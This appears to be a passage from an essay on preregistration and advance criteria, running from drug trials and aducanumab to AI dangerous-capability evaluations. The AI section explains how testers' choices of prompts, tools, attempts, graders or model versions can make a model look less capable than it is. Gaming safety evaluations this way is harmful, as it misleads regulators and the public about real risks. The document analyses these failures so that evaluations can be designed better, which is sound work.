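Maziarz expects preregistration to achieve less than reformers hope, even if the registered plan leaves no choices open and researchers follow it perfectly. Researchers still have to decide what to register. Experienced researchers often know which designs tend to produce large effects, and journals reward results that differ from earlier ones. Researchers can therefore pick a promising approach first and then register it, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

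A drug company, for instance, might register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. It might also test an old antihistamine against a sugar pill rather than a placebo that dries the mouth as the drug does. Patients who got a dry mouth from the placebo might think they were taking the real drug and report feeling better, which would make the drug's advantage look smaller.

Maziarz's main concern is that if each team chooses a design unlike those already published, in the hope of a new result, a field's literature will fill up with careful, preregistered studies that contradict one another. He cites evidence that differences in design change results about as much as differences in analysis do.

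The best reply is that pre-hacking, unlike p-hacking, does not make each test more likely to produce a false positive. If a drug does nothing for anyone and the trial is otherwise sound, choosing the patients in advance leaves the false positive rate at 5%. Selecting patients raises the measured benefit when the drug helps only some of them. Suppose it improves a symptom score by eight points in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. A trial of that quarter should find an improvement of about eight points, and a trial of everyone should find about two. Both results would be correct, and a reader would be misled only by assuming that the first applied to everyone. Maziarz acknowledges that pre-hacking counts as p-hacking only on a loose definition.

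This reply defends the individual result, but not the hope that preregistration will end the replication crisis. Comparing a drug with a sugar pill when a better comparison is available can also mislead people about what the drug does, however early the researchers chose the sugar pill. Readers have to judge from the plan itself whether a test was hard to pass, because they can't learn that from the registration date.

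Readers can infer something about how researchers chose a test from when they stated the hypothesis. Suppose two papers report the same result with p = .04. One team registered its only test beforehand. The other says it ran one test, but readers think there is an even chance that it would have tried up to 20 independent tests and reported any success. If there were no effect, the first team would have had a 5% chance of finding something to report. For the second team, readers should put the chance at about 35%, halfway between 5% and 64%. If the second team could prove in some other way that it had settled on a single test in advance, readers would have no reason to prefer the registered paper.

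## Fixing the criteria for a decision before the evidence

Someone who has to fill a job or decide whether to license a drug may have a reason to prefer one answer, and can adjust the standard for success to favor it, just as a researcher can adjust an analysis. This person must eventually choose, whereas a reader who doubts a study can wait for another one.

### Deciding what a job requires

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three experiments on how people judge job applicants. In one, participants assessed candidates for police chief. Some candidates were streetwise but had little formal education, while others were well educated but had little experience on the street. The researchers varied whether each description had a man's or a woman's name. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had, but they did not do the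 same for the woman. They did not think the men were tougher or better educated than women with the same description.

In the last experiment, some participants rated how important each qualification was before they learned the applicant's sex, and they did not favour the man. This suggests that the bias worked through the choice of criteria. Evaluators would find such a bias hard to notice in themselves, because street experience and education are both sensible things to want in a police chief. The participants who shifted their criteria also tended to consider themselves more objective.

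The original samples were small, however. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief experiment with a larger sample and found no overall shift in the criteria. Male participants slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants had no consistent preference. Of 194 scientists who forecast the result, 184 had expected the male participants to favour the man. The original finding may have been a false positive, attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have learned to avoid looking sexist in experiments. Those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman.

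Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) knew of no other study showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias in evaluations. The best-known evidence for agreeing on hiring criteria in advance is therefore one small experiment, which relied on an effect that later failed to replicate.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), a doctoral thesis supervised by Brian Nosek, offers better evidence from a different setting. Participants read about studies comparing day care with care at home, some using random assignment and others statistical matching. Those who made no commitment tended to reject the method whose results contradicted their beliefs. Those who first had to state which method they considered more valid did not, and they changed their minds more.

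When Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data, they looked at people who used day care, or planned to, but believed that home care was better. These people had reason to hope that they were wrong, yet they judged the studies by what they believed. The experiment therefore shows that committing to criteria in advance can reduce the influence of beliefs, but it provides little evidence about the influence of wishes, which is the bigger worry when a company judges its own product.

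Criteria fixed in advance can also be too vague to prevent bias. Blair-Loy and colleagues studied a university engineering department whose professors scored 62 shortlisted candidates on criteria they had agreed on beforehand, such as research productivity. Women scored 0.36 points lower for productivity, on a scale from 0 to 4, than men of the same seniority with the same number of articles. Three of the nine professors hired while the department used the scores were women, compared with one of nine before, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The professors had agreed to judge productivity without agreeing on what would count as excellent. Counting articles would have left less room for bias, but it would have been a cruder measure of a scientist.

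### How drug trials define success

Drug regulators have the most developed system for fixing criteria in advance. The European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the European edition of the international guideline E9. Under it, researchers name a primary endpoint before the trial. This is the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds, such as the share of patients who die within a year. Researchers can measure many other outcomes, but a company that misses its primary endpoint cannot normally use one of them to claim success.

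A separate statistical analysis plan sets out the calculations. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which treatment. Statisticians can revise the plan while the trial is blinded, for instance after noticing that many patients have dropped out, but they must finalise it before anyone reveals the treatments. The physicists' blind analysis follows the same principle. If the right test depends on the data, the plan can include a fixed rule for choosing it.

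### Stopping a trial early

Someone has to check the results of a long trial along the way, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a treatment that the data already show to be worse. But if researchers test a useless drug at the 5% level five times at even intervals, and stop at the first significant result, they will find a false effect about 14% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by setting stopping boundaries before the trial starts. These are stricter significance levels for each check. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same level at every check. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and then relaxes. With five checks, both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

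| Check | p-value needed to stop (Pocock) | p-value needed to stop (O'Brien and Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| First | .016 | .000005 |
| Second | .016 | .001 |
| Third | .016 | .008 |
| Fourth | .016 | .023 |
| Final | .016 | .041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which allows an early stop only for an overwhelming result but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as if there had been no earlier looks at the data.

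In many large trials, an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians makes these checks. The board sees the results for each treatment and recommends whether to continue, while the company and the patients' doctors remain blind. In 1986 the board overseeing the first large trial of the AIDS drug AZT recommended ending the use of placebo after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT.

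A board can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning it has little chance of succeeding. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Suppose half of the 200 students in the walking study have finished, and the walkers are ahead by half a word. The study's chance of ending with a significant result is only about 4% if the true advantage is half a word, but about 39% if it is the two words the researchers hoped for. A rule to stop whenever conditional power falls below 20% would end the study under the first assumption but not the second, so the plan has to specify which assumption to use.

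### Showing that a drug is not much worse

When an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. A company can instead compare its drug with the existing treatment and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show this, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore agree in advance on a margin, M, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the logic in a guidance document, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If C is the effect of the existing drug (the control) and T is the effect of the new one (the test drug), the hypotheses are:

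- null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- alternative hypothesis: C − T < M

In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the drugs are equally good. In this test, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin M, and the company has to disprove it. The new drug passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M, so a drug that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing.

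Suppose an existing antibiotic cures about 80% of patients, and the regulator and the company agree on a margin of 10 percentage points. Four trials might turn out as follows.

| Patients per group | Cured by existing drug | Cured by new drug | 95% interval for the loss, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 78% | −9.3 to 13.3 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 300 | 80% | 78% | −4.5 to 8.5 | Non-inferior |
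| 3,000 | 80% | 77% | 0.9 to 5.1 | Non-inferior, though slightly worse |
| 300 | 80% | 60% | 12.8 to 27.2 | Worse by more than the margin |

The two trials with a cure rate of 78% differ only in size, and an ordinary test would find no significant difference between the drugs in either. The smaller trial fails because its data are compatible with a loss of 13 points, and the company has to recruit more patients for the drug to pass. If regulators approved every drug that nobody had proved to be worse, companies would do best to run trials too small to detect a difference. In the trial with 3,000 patients per group, the new drug almost certainly cures fewer people, but it passes because everyone agreed beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 10 points.

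The FDA does not allow the margin to exceed the existing drug's whole advantage over placebo, estimated from earlier trials, and usually wants it to be smaller. If 60% of patients would recover without treatment and 80% recover with the existing antibiotic, the antibiotic adds 20 percentage points. A new drug that passes with a margin of 10 points should then keep at least half of that benefit. Cutting the margin to 5 points would require about four times as many patients, which gives companies a reason to argue for a wide one.

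Careless research can also help a company pass. Suppose the new drug's true cure rate is 15 percentage points lower than the old one's, but a third of the patients in each group never take their pills. The measured difference will shrink to about 10 points. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft issued for consultation, warns that a trial with little ability to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. Such flaws make it harder to show that a drug is better, but they can make it easier to show that a drug is no worse or that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability.

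Researchers can use the same reasoning to test safety. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of heart attacks and similar events before approval. Makers that had not also ruled out a 30% increase by then had to do so in a further trial after approval. This let patients get a drug sooner while still requiring stronger evidence of its safety. In 2020 the FDA proposed dropping the requirement, after none of the completed trials had found an increase in this risk.

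The criteria fixed in advance determine what a trial has shown, but passing the agreed test does not guarantee approval. The European Medicines Agency says in its draft that regulators will still weigh benefits against risks and consider how well the researchers designed and ran the trial.

### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a notorious example of how much this discretion matters. It is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brains of people with the disease. In 2015 the American company Biogen began two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The primary endpoint was the change in an 18-point score of memory and everyday functioning, on which higher numbers are worse.

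The plan called for a futility analysis once about half the patients had had time to finish. The trials would stop if conditional power was below 20%, calculated by pooling data from both trials on the assumption that the drug would work equally well in each. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after the monitoring board's analysis showed that success was unlikely.

More patients had completed treatment while the analysis was under way. When Biogen included their data, the two trials gave conflicting results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a slowing of 22% (p = .012). In ENGAGE, they declined by 0.03 points more. In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all. It argued that a change in the dosing rules midway through had allowed more patients in EMERGE to receive the full high dose. The explanation was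 plausible, but Biogen offered it after seeing which trial had succeeded.

The FDA usually expects two successful trials. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, both trials will succeed about once in 1,600 attempts, and at least one will succeed about once in 20. Treating EMERGE as the real result and explaining ENGAGE away therefore made the test much easier to pass.

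In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given everything else they had seen. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewer had also found the evidence insufficient. An FDA official told the panel at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about.

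In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it reduced amyloid. The agency used accelerated approval, which it had created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. This procedure allows approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Three of the agency's advisers resigned after the decision.

A surrogate endpoint can be badly misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. When researchers tested the drugs against placebo in the late 1980s, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Similarly, aducanumab cleared amyloid in the ENGAGE trial, but patients did not benefit.

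Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year. In December 2021, European regulators recommended against approving it. The following April, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Few people took the drug. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end early the follow-up trial that the FDA had required, which might have settled whether the drug helps patients. The company said it wanted to spend the money on other treatments.

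Fixing the criteria in advance still helped. Because Biogen had named its endpoint and analysis, everyone could see that ENGAGE had failed and that the explanation about dosing came later. The advisers had a standard to judge the evidence by, and nearly all of them applied it.

But the futility rule was badly designed, because it assumed the two trials would turn out alike. Biogen later calculated that EMERGE would not have met the rule if its data had been analysed separately. By stopping both trials, the company lost the chance to collect complete results from either. Nothing bound the FDA to the original endpoint either, and it based its approval on a different outcome after seeing the results. Researchers sometimes do the same in journal articles, but the FDA did so openly.

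The FDA may have been partly right about amyloid. In 2022 a similar antibody, lecanemab, met its primary endpoint in a large trial, slowing decline by 0.45 points on the same scale over 18 months, and the FDA gave it full approval the next year. That result makes it more plausible that aducanumab had some effect, but it doesn't show that the evidence available in 2021 was good enough for approval. About a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had also developed brain swelling visible on scans.

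### What changes when someone has to act

A plan for a decision needs to specify what happens while the evidence is inconclusive, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs. A scientist can leave a question open for years with little harm, but a regulator who waits for better evidence is refusing the drug in the meantime, and people with early Alzheimer's may lose abilities that later approval will not restore. In the AZT trial, more patients would probably have died if the trial had continued to its planned end.

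The two possible mistakes also have different costs. Let p be the probability that a drug is bad, A the harm from approving a bad drug and R the harm from refusing a good one. Approval does less expected harm than refusal if

p × A < (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p < R / (A + R)

If approving a bad drug does nine times as much harm as refusing a good one, a regulator should approve a drug only when the probability that it is bad is below 10%. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. The conventional significance level of .05 does not depend on these harms.

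Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. In the antibiotic trial with 300 patients per group, a regulator could demand a 99% confidence interval instead of a 95% one. A drug that was worse by the full margin would then pass 0.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, but a drug exactly as good as the old one would fail about 31% of the time instead of 14%. A larger trial can reduce both risks but causes more delay. Regulators have good reason to choose this balance before the results arrive, since someone who already wants to approve a drug can easily decide that delay is the greater harm.

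Somebody also needs the authority to enforce the criteria. If researchers depart from a registered plan, readers can discount the paper, and little further enforcement is needed. But discounting the approval of a bad drug afterwards does not help patients it has already harmed. In the aducanumab case, the monitoring board and the outside experts could only give advice, and the FDA ignored the experts' vote. The FDA could not make Medicare pay for the drug, however, and Medicare's refusal did far more than the vote to limit how many people took it.

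Letting someone override a rule can be useful, because rules contain mistakes. If the monitoring board had been free to judge the two trials separately, EMERGE might have continued and produced a clearer answer. But if the person who can override the rule also wants the product approved, fixing the criteria in advance mostly just makes it easier for others to see what happened.

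## Analytic flexibility in AI evaluations

People who test AI models can often repeat an evaluation the same afternoon with a different prompt, whereas no company can run a two-year drug trial twenty times and submit the best one. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that can change the outcome of an experiment on an AI agent, from the wording of the instructions to the handling of refusals, and many of them have no standard setting.

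Her list concerns experiments on how AI agents behave, but people who run dangerous-capability evaluations face most of the same choices. Any of these eight can make a model look less capable than it is.

| Choice | How it could lower the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The testers keep the first wording they tried, though a clearer one would have produced more correct answers. |
| Tools | The model has to work without software that a real user would give it. |
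| Number of attempts | The model gets one try at each task, though an attacker could try fifty times. |
| Computing time | A limit on length cuts the model off before it finishes. |
| Task subset | The testers drop tasks that seem flawed, and most of them are tasks the model solved. |
| Grader | The grader gives no credit for an answer that is almost complete. |
| Human baseline | The testers compare the model with leading specialists instead of ordinary professionals. |
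| Model version | The testers use an early version, or one that still refuses dangerous requests. |

Changing only the number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it will score about 10% with one attempt per task and about 65% with ten. Which score is more relevant depends on the threat being evaluated. Someone breaking into a computer network can often try again at once, while someone growing a virus may need weeks to learn that a step has failed.

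Some of these choices have good reasons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of a published biology test into open-ended ones when it evaluated its model o3. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, which is plausible, but a harder test also produces lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues are more critical of reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards on, because such a model may be much more dangerous once users get around them.

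### When a low score is the convenient result

Researchers who p-hack usually want to find an effect, while a developer that tests its own model for a dangerous ability usually hopes not to find it. Careless measurement and small samples therefore make the developer's preferred result more likely.

The developer's testers can bias the result by stopping work on the prompt once the score is low enough, even if they don't try several set-ups and hide the bad ones. They may also look for faults in the tasks when a score is worryingly high, but never ask whether a better prompt would have raised a low score. Statisticians call this kind of problem a "garden of forking paths", and it is hard to spot because every step looks like ordinary diligence.

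An ordinary significance test offers little protection, because the 5% significance level limits only the chance of calling a safe model dangerous. Suppose a developer will treat a model as safe unless it solves significantly more than 20% of a certain kind of task. With 20 tasks, the model would need at least eight successes to count as dangerous, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short about 77% of the time. With 100 tasks, it would need at least 28 successes and would still fall short about 30% of the time. The developer should instead have to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, just as a non-inferiority trial has to reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse.

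### A worked threshold

Suppose the developer wants to claim that its model succeeds on fewer than 20% of such tasks. The null hypothesis is then that the true success rate is 20% or more. The developer gives the model 100 independent tasks, each of which it either solves or doesn't. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the chance of c or fewer successes is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(100 − i), summed from i = 0 to c

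where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tasks the model solves. The chance is 4.7% for c = 13 and 8.0% for c = 14. To keep the risk of a wrong pass below 5%, the plan should therefore require at most 13 successes. At the other end, a model with a true rate of 20% would get 28 or more successes only 3.4% of the time, so a result that high would be good evidence that the model is above the limit.

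| Successes out of 100 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | The model is below 20%. |
| 14 to 27 | Grey zone: the test shows neither. |
| 28 or more | The model is above 20%. |

The grey zone is wide, and many safe models will land in it. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass about 88% of the time, but one with a rate of 15% would pass only about 35% of the time. A developer can improve these odds by running a bigger test, which gives it a reason to test more thoroughly. With 400 tasks, the grey zone would shrink to between 67 and 93 successes, or about 17% to 23%, and the model with a 15% rate would pass about 82% of the time.

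If the testers try five set-ups and report only the lowest score, that score is much more likely to meet the criterion by chance. Suppose each set-up has a true success rate of 20% and the results are independent. Each set-up then has a 4.7% chance of giving 13 or fewer successes, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵, or about 21%. If all five set-ups use the same tasks, the results will be correlated and the chance will be somewhat lower.

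A statistician could correct for this by requiring 10 or fewer successes, which brings the risk back down to about 3%. But the test is meant to find out what the model can do when someone uses it well, and this correction doesn't help with that. A better plan would require the highest of the five scores to be 13 or below. If any set-up has a true rate of 20% or more, the chance of a wrong pass is then at most 4.7%, however many others the testers try. Safe models will fail more often under this plan, though. A model with a true rate of 10% in all five set-ups would pass only about 52% of the time if the results were independent, so the developer would again need more tasks.

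The tasks also have to be independent. If the 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model solves either all or none of each group, then 13 or fewer successes means it solved at most two groups. A model with a true success rate of 20% would do that about 21% of the time.

Weak elicitation can do more damage than any of this. Suppose a model can solve 25% of the tasks with good software tools and 10% without them. It would pass about 88% of the time if testers left out the tools, but less than 1% of the time if they supplied them. Without the tools, adding tasks would only make the wrong answer more certain. The plan must also cover elicitation, for instance by listing the tools, the number of attempts and the minimum time testers must spend improving the prompts. Nobody can know the best prompt in advance, so the plan should let testers go beyond this minimum as long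 as the highest score counts.

### How far the choices move results

Vaccaro ran a simulation to see how much such choices matter. She asked whether AI models show anchoring, the tendency of people who have just seen a number to give estimates close to it. She combined nine models, three kinds of background instruction, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above one.

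A researcher could pick from these versions to report that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even choose three models that agree and present this as a check on the finding. Some of the spread may come from real differences in how prone models are to anchoring and how much questions invite it, rather than from arbitrary choices. Vaccaro does not claim to settle whether AI models anchor. But if a paper reported only one version, its readers would not know about the others.

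The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of prompt. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered test of whether AI models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Two AI graders scored the answers for harmful omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. The second grader found no such omission in 477 of the 551 answers where the first had found one. Both found that the models left out more on average when the question came from a patient, but the first put the difference at 0.38 points and the second at 0.22.

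Excluding blank answers reversed the result for one model, GPT-5.2. It returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached the limit on output length. GPT-5.2 seems to serve patients better than doctors if the blanks count as the worst possible omissions, but it withholds more from patients, by 0.41 points, if they are excluded. Either rule is defensible, but Gringras had registered the exclusion rule, so readers need not suspect that he chose it for its result.

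Gringras did not keep to his whole plan. It ruled out using scores from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores from the first grader came from one. He also lost the detailed records for the other 245, so nobody can fully recheck some of the analyses. He had too few models to test a hypothesis about the effect of safety training. He discloses all of this and discusses the departure from the plan in an appendix. Most of the early preregistered psychology papers that Claesen and colleagues checked were less open. Readers can discount the results that depend on pilot data, but the lost records remain a serious weakness.

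Vaccaro's template covers most of the choices that caused trouble here. It asks researchers to record the exact model version and the date they used it, its settings, the full text of every prompt, the grading model and its prompt, and the rule for refusals and blank answers. They also record any planned changes to the test, such as adding more context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and state how many prompts and which models they tried before registering. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern.

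The economist John Horton and two colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer discourages anyone from searching for a result. Horton and his colleagues have a point when the model and prompts are public, since sceptics can then try other prompts just as cheaply. Outsiders can't do this when the model is unreleased and the tasks are secret, so low cost mainly helps the developer in safety testing.

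Dishonest researchers can still try several versions first, register the one that gives the result they want, and lie about the pilot. Vaccaro accepts this and argues only that a dated record makes the lie riskier.

### Writing the test before the model exists

One way to stop researchers from searching for a favorable result before they register is to make them register before the model they will use is released. Scientists increasingly use AI models to sort or label large collections of text, and can reword the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their procedure using existing models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released.

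They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, AI models judged whether scientific peer reviews were written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so people presumably wrote them all. In the other, the models read a person's food diary entries from two consecutive days and said on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time.

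Thomas and colleagues ran 11 set-ups on 20 models. They counted a set-up as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. Roughly 73% of the hacks in each task failed on the next model (17 of 23 for reviews and 32 of 44 for diaries). They also registered their own protocol on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

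In the diary task, only about a quarter of all usable results reached the 53% line, so a set-up picked at random would have failed on the next model about three times in four, which is close to the 73%. Searching for a set-up that worked on the old model therefore gave the researcher no visible advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. The remaining false results are due in large part to the low bar, since tossing a coin for each of 100 diaries would give at least 53 correct answers about 31% of the time.

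The protocol did less well in the review task. About one in eight results crossed the threshold overall, but about one in four successful hacks worked again on the next model, so some hacks seem to carry over. Researchers who choose their set-up to game the protocol could improve their odds a little further, although at least 60% of hacks still failed under the two strategies that Thomas and colleagues tried. The delay is modest, with a median wait of about ten days for the next model if someone registered on a random day during the study period.

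A developer that wants to release a particular model cannot wait and test a different one, but it can write the test before that model exists, using earlier models to settle the tasks, the grader and the success criterion. A prompt tuned to one model often fails on the next. Thomas and colleagues welcome this because it exposes false findings, but in a safety test it could produce a falsely low score. A developer that registers its prompts early should therefore also commit to looking for better ones once the new model is ready.

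### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Tests on a computer may be weak evidence of whether AI would help a beginner do dangerous hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. It randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

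| When | What the researchers settled |
|---|---|
| Before participants began | The main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks; a one-sided test of whether AI helped; and the procedure for random assignment |
| During or after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI | The full statistical analysis plan, a test better suited to small numbers, and a lower success criterion for one of the core tasks |
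| After seeing the results | An analysis that pooled all five tasks |

The researchers made both changes in the second row while still blind to which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one group. Without that blinding, the changes could have been a serious problem. The researchers cut the success criterion for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. They replaced the planned test because so few people had succeeded.

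Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = .059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in this task was larger and significant (p = .025). Researchers free to choose their main analysis afterwards could have led with that result, but under the plan the main analysis compared everyone assigned to each group.

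This result leaves open whether AI helps. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled a beginner's chances or cut them by about three-quarters.

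The result is more reassuring, however, when measured in percentage points. The data are compatible with AI adding up to about 7 points to the success rate, but not 15. The trial would be inconclusive under the criterion "AI must not double a beginner's chances" and a clear pass under "AI must not add 15 points". The registered test included no such limit, so anyone who sets one now, knowing the result, can choose whether the trial passes.

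Elicitation was also weak. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations, which found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result is weaker evidence about current models than about those of mid-2025.

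The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners working on computer-based biology problems were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners were not using the models to their full potential. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites the contrast between the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A developer that saw both results before choosing between these tests could support either conclusion about its model.

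Trials like Active Site's are also slow. One of the researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and that a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year, at roughly $2 million each, to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. That would work only if a company can restrict a model after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model's files.

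The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. These predictions make it harder to say afterwards that the result was obvious.

The forecasters also estimated how future results would change their view of the risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are only opinion, but they connect a test result to a level of risk before anyone knows the result, as a success criterion for a safety decision must also do.

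### What developers report

Outsiders can check a developer's choices only if its reports describe them. McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under it, a report should give the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and how the grader was checked. The report should also state what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and whether the developer registered these conditions beforehand. Finally, it should state how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

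A developer can satisfy STREAM's preregistration item by saying that it preregistered nothing. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a full description of a weak test would satisfy it. Even so, a reader who knew the elicitation methods and the number of runs could often tell that the test was weak.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 52 papers about how to evaluate AI to build a broader framework, which includes preregistering a test's design and committing to a protocol before running it. The team then built an online system that fills in a standard card for each published result. It left these two items off the cards and to separate registries because it feared that asking evaluators for information they had not published elsewhere would discourage them.

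The cards covered roughly 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of those results were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% margin about half the time. These are mostly ordinary benchmarks rather than safety tests, and a missing setting does not mean that anyone chose it to get a particular score. But differences of that size could easily move a model into or out of a grey zone.

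### Secret tests and suspicious models

Developers have good reason not to publish everything. A test question about making a biological weapon may help someone make one, and any question that reaches the internet may end up in the next model's training data. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online proposal for a registry, ended by doubting the idea, partly because much safety work is private and obvious gaps in a public registry could point people towards dangerous research that others had left out.

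A third party could hold the sensitive parts instead. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include its statement in the public report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their materials if this was safe, and otherwise show them to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, they could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model was below a threshold.

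A developer could also seal its plan with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used hashes to lock the prompts, predictions and pass marks for a test of physical reasoning. If Zhang found a mistake later, he kept the old plan, made a new version with its own hash and flagged the change. He published his materials, but a developer could publish only the hash and show the file to an auditor after the test.

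The hash proves that the file has not changed, but it does not prove that the developer sealed only one file. A developer could seal ten plans with ten different criteria and later reveal only the one its model had passed. An independent registry would prevent this by recording every plan a developer files and requiring a result for each. It would also supply a trustworthy date, since the owner of a computer archive can often rewrite the archive's history.

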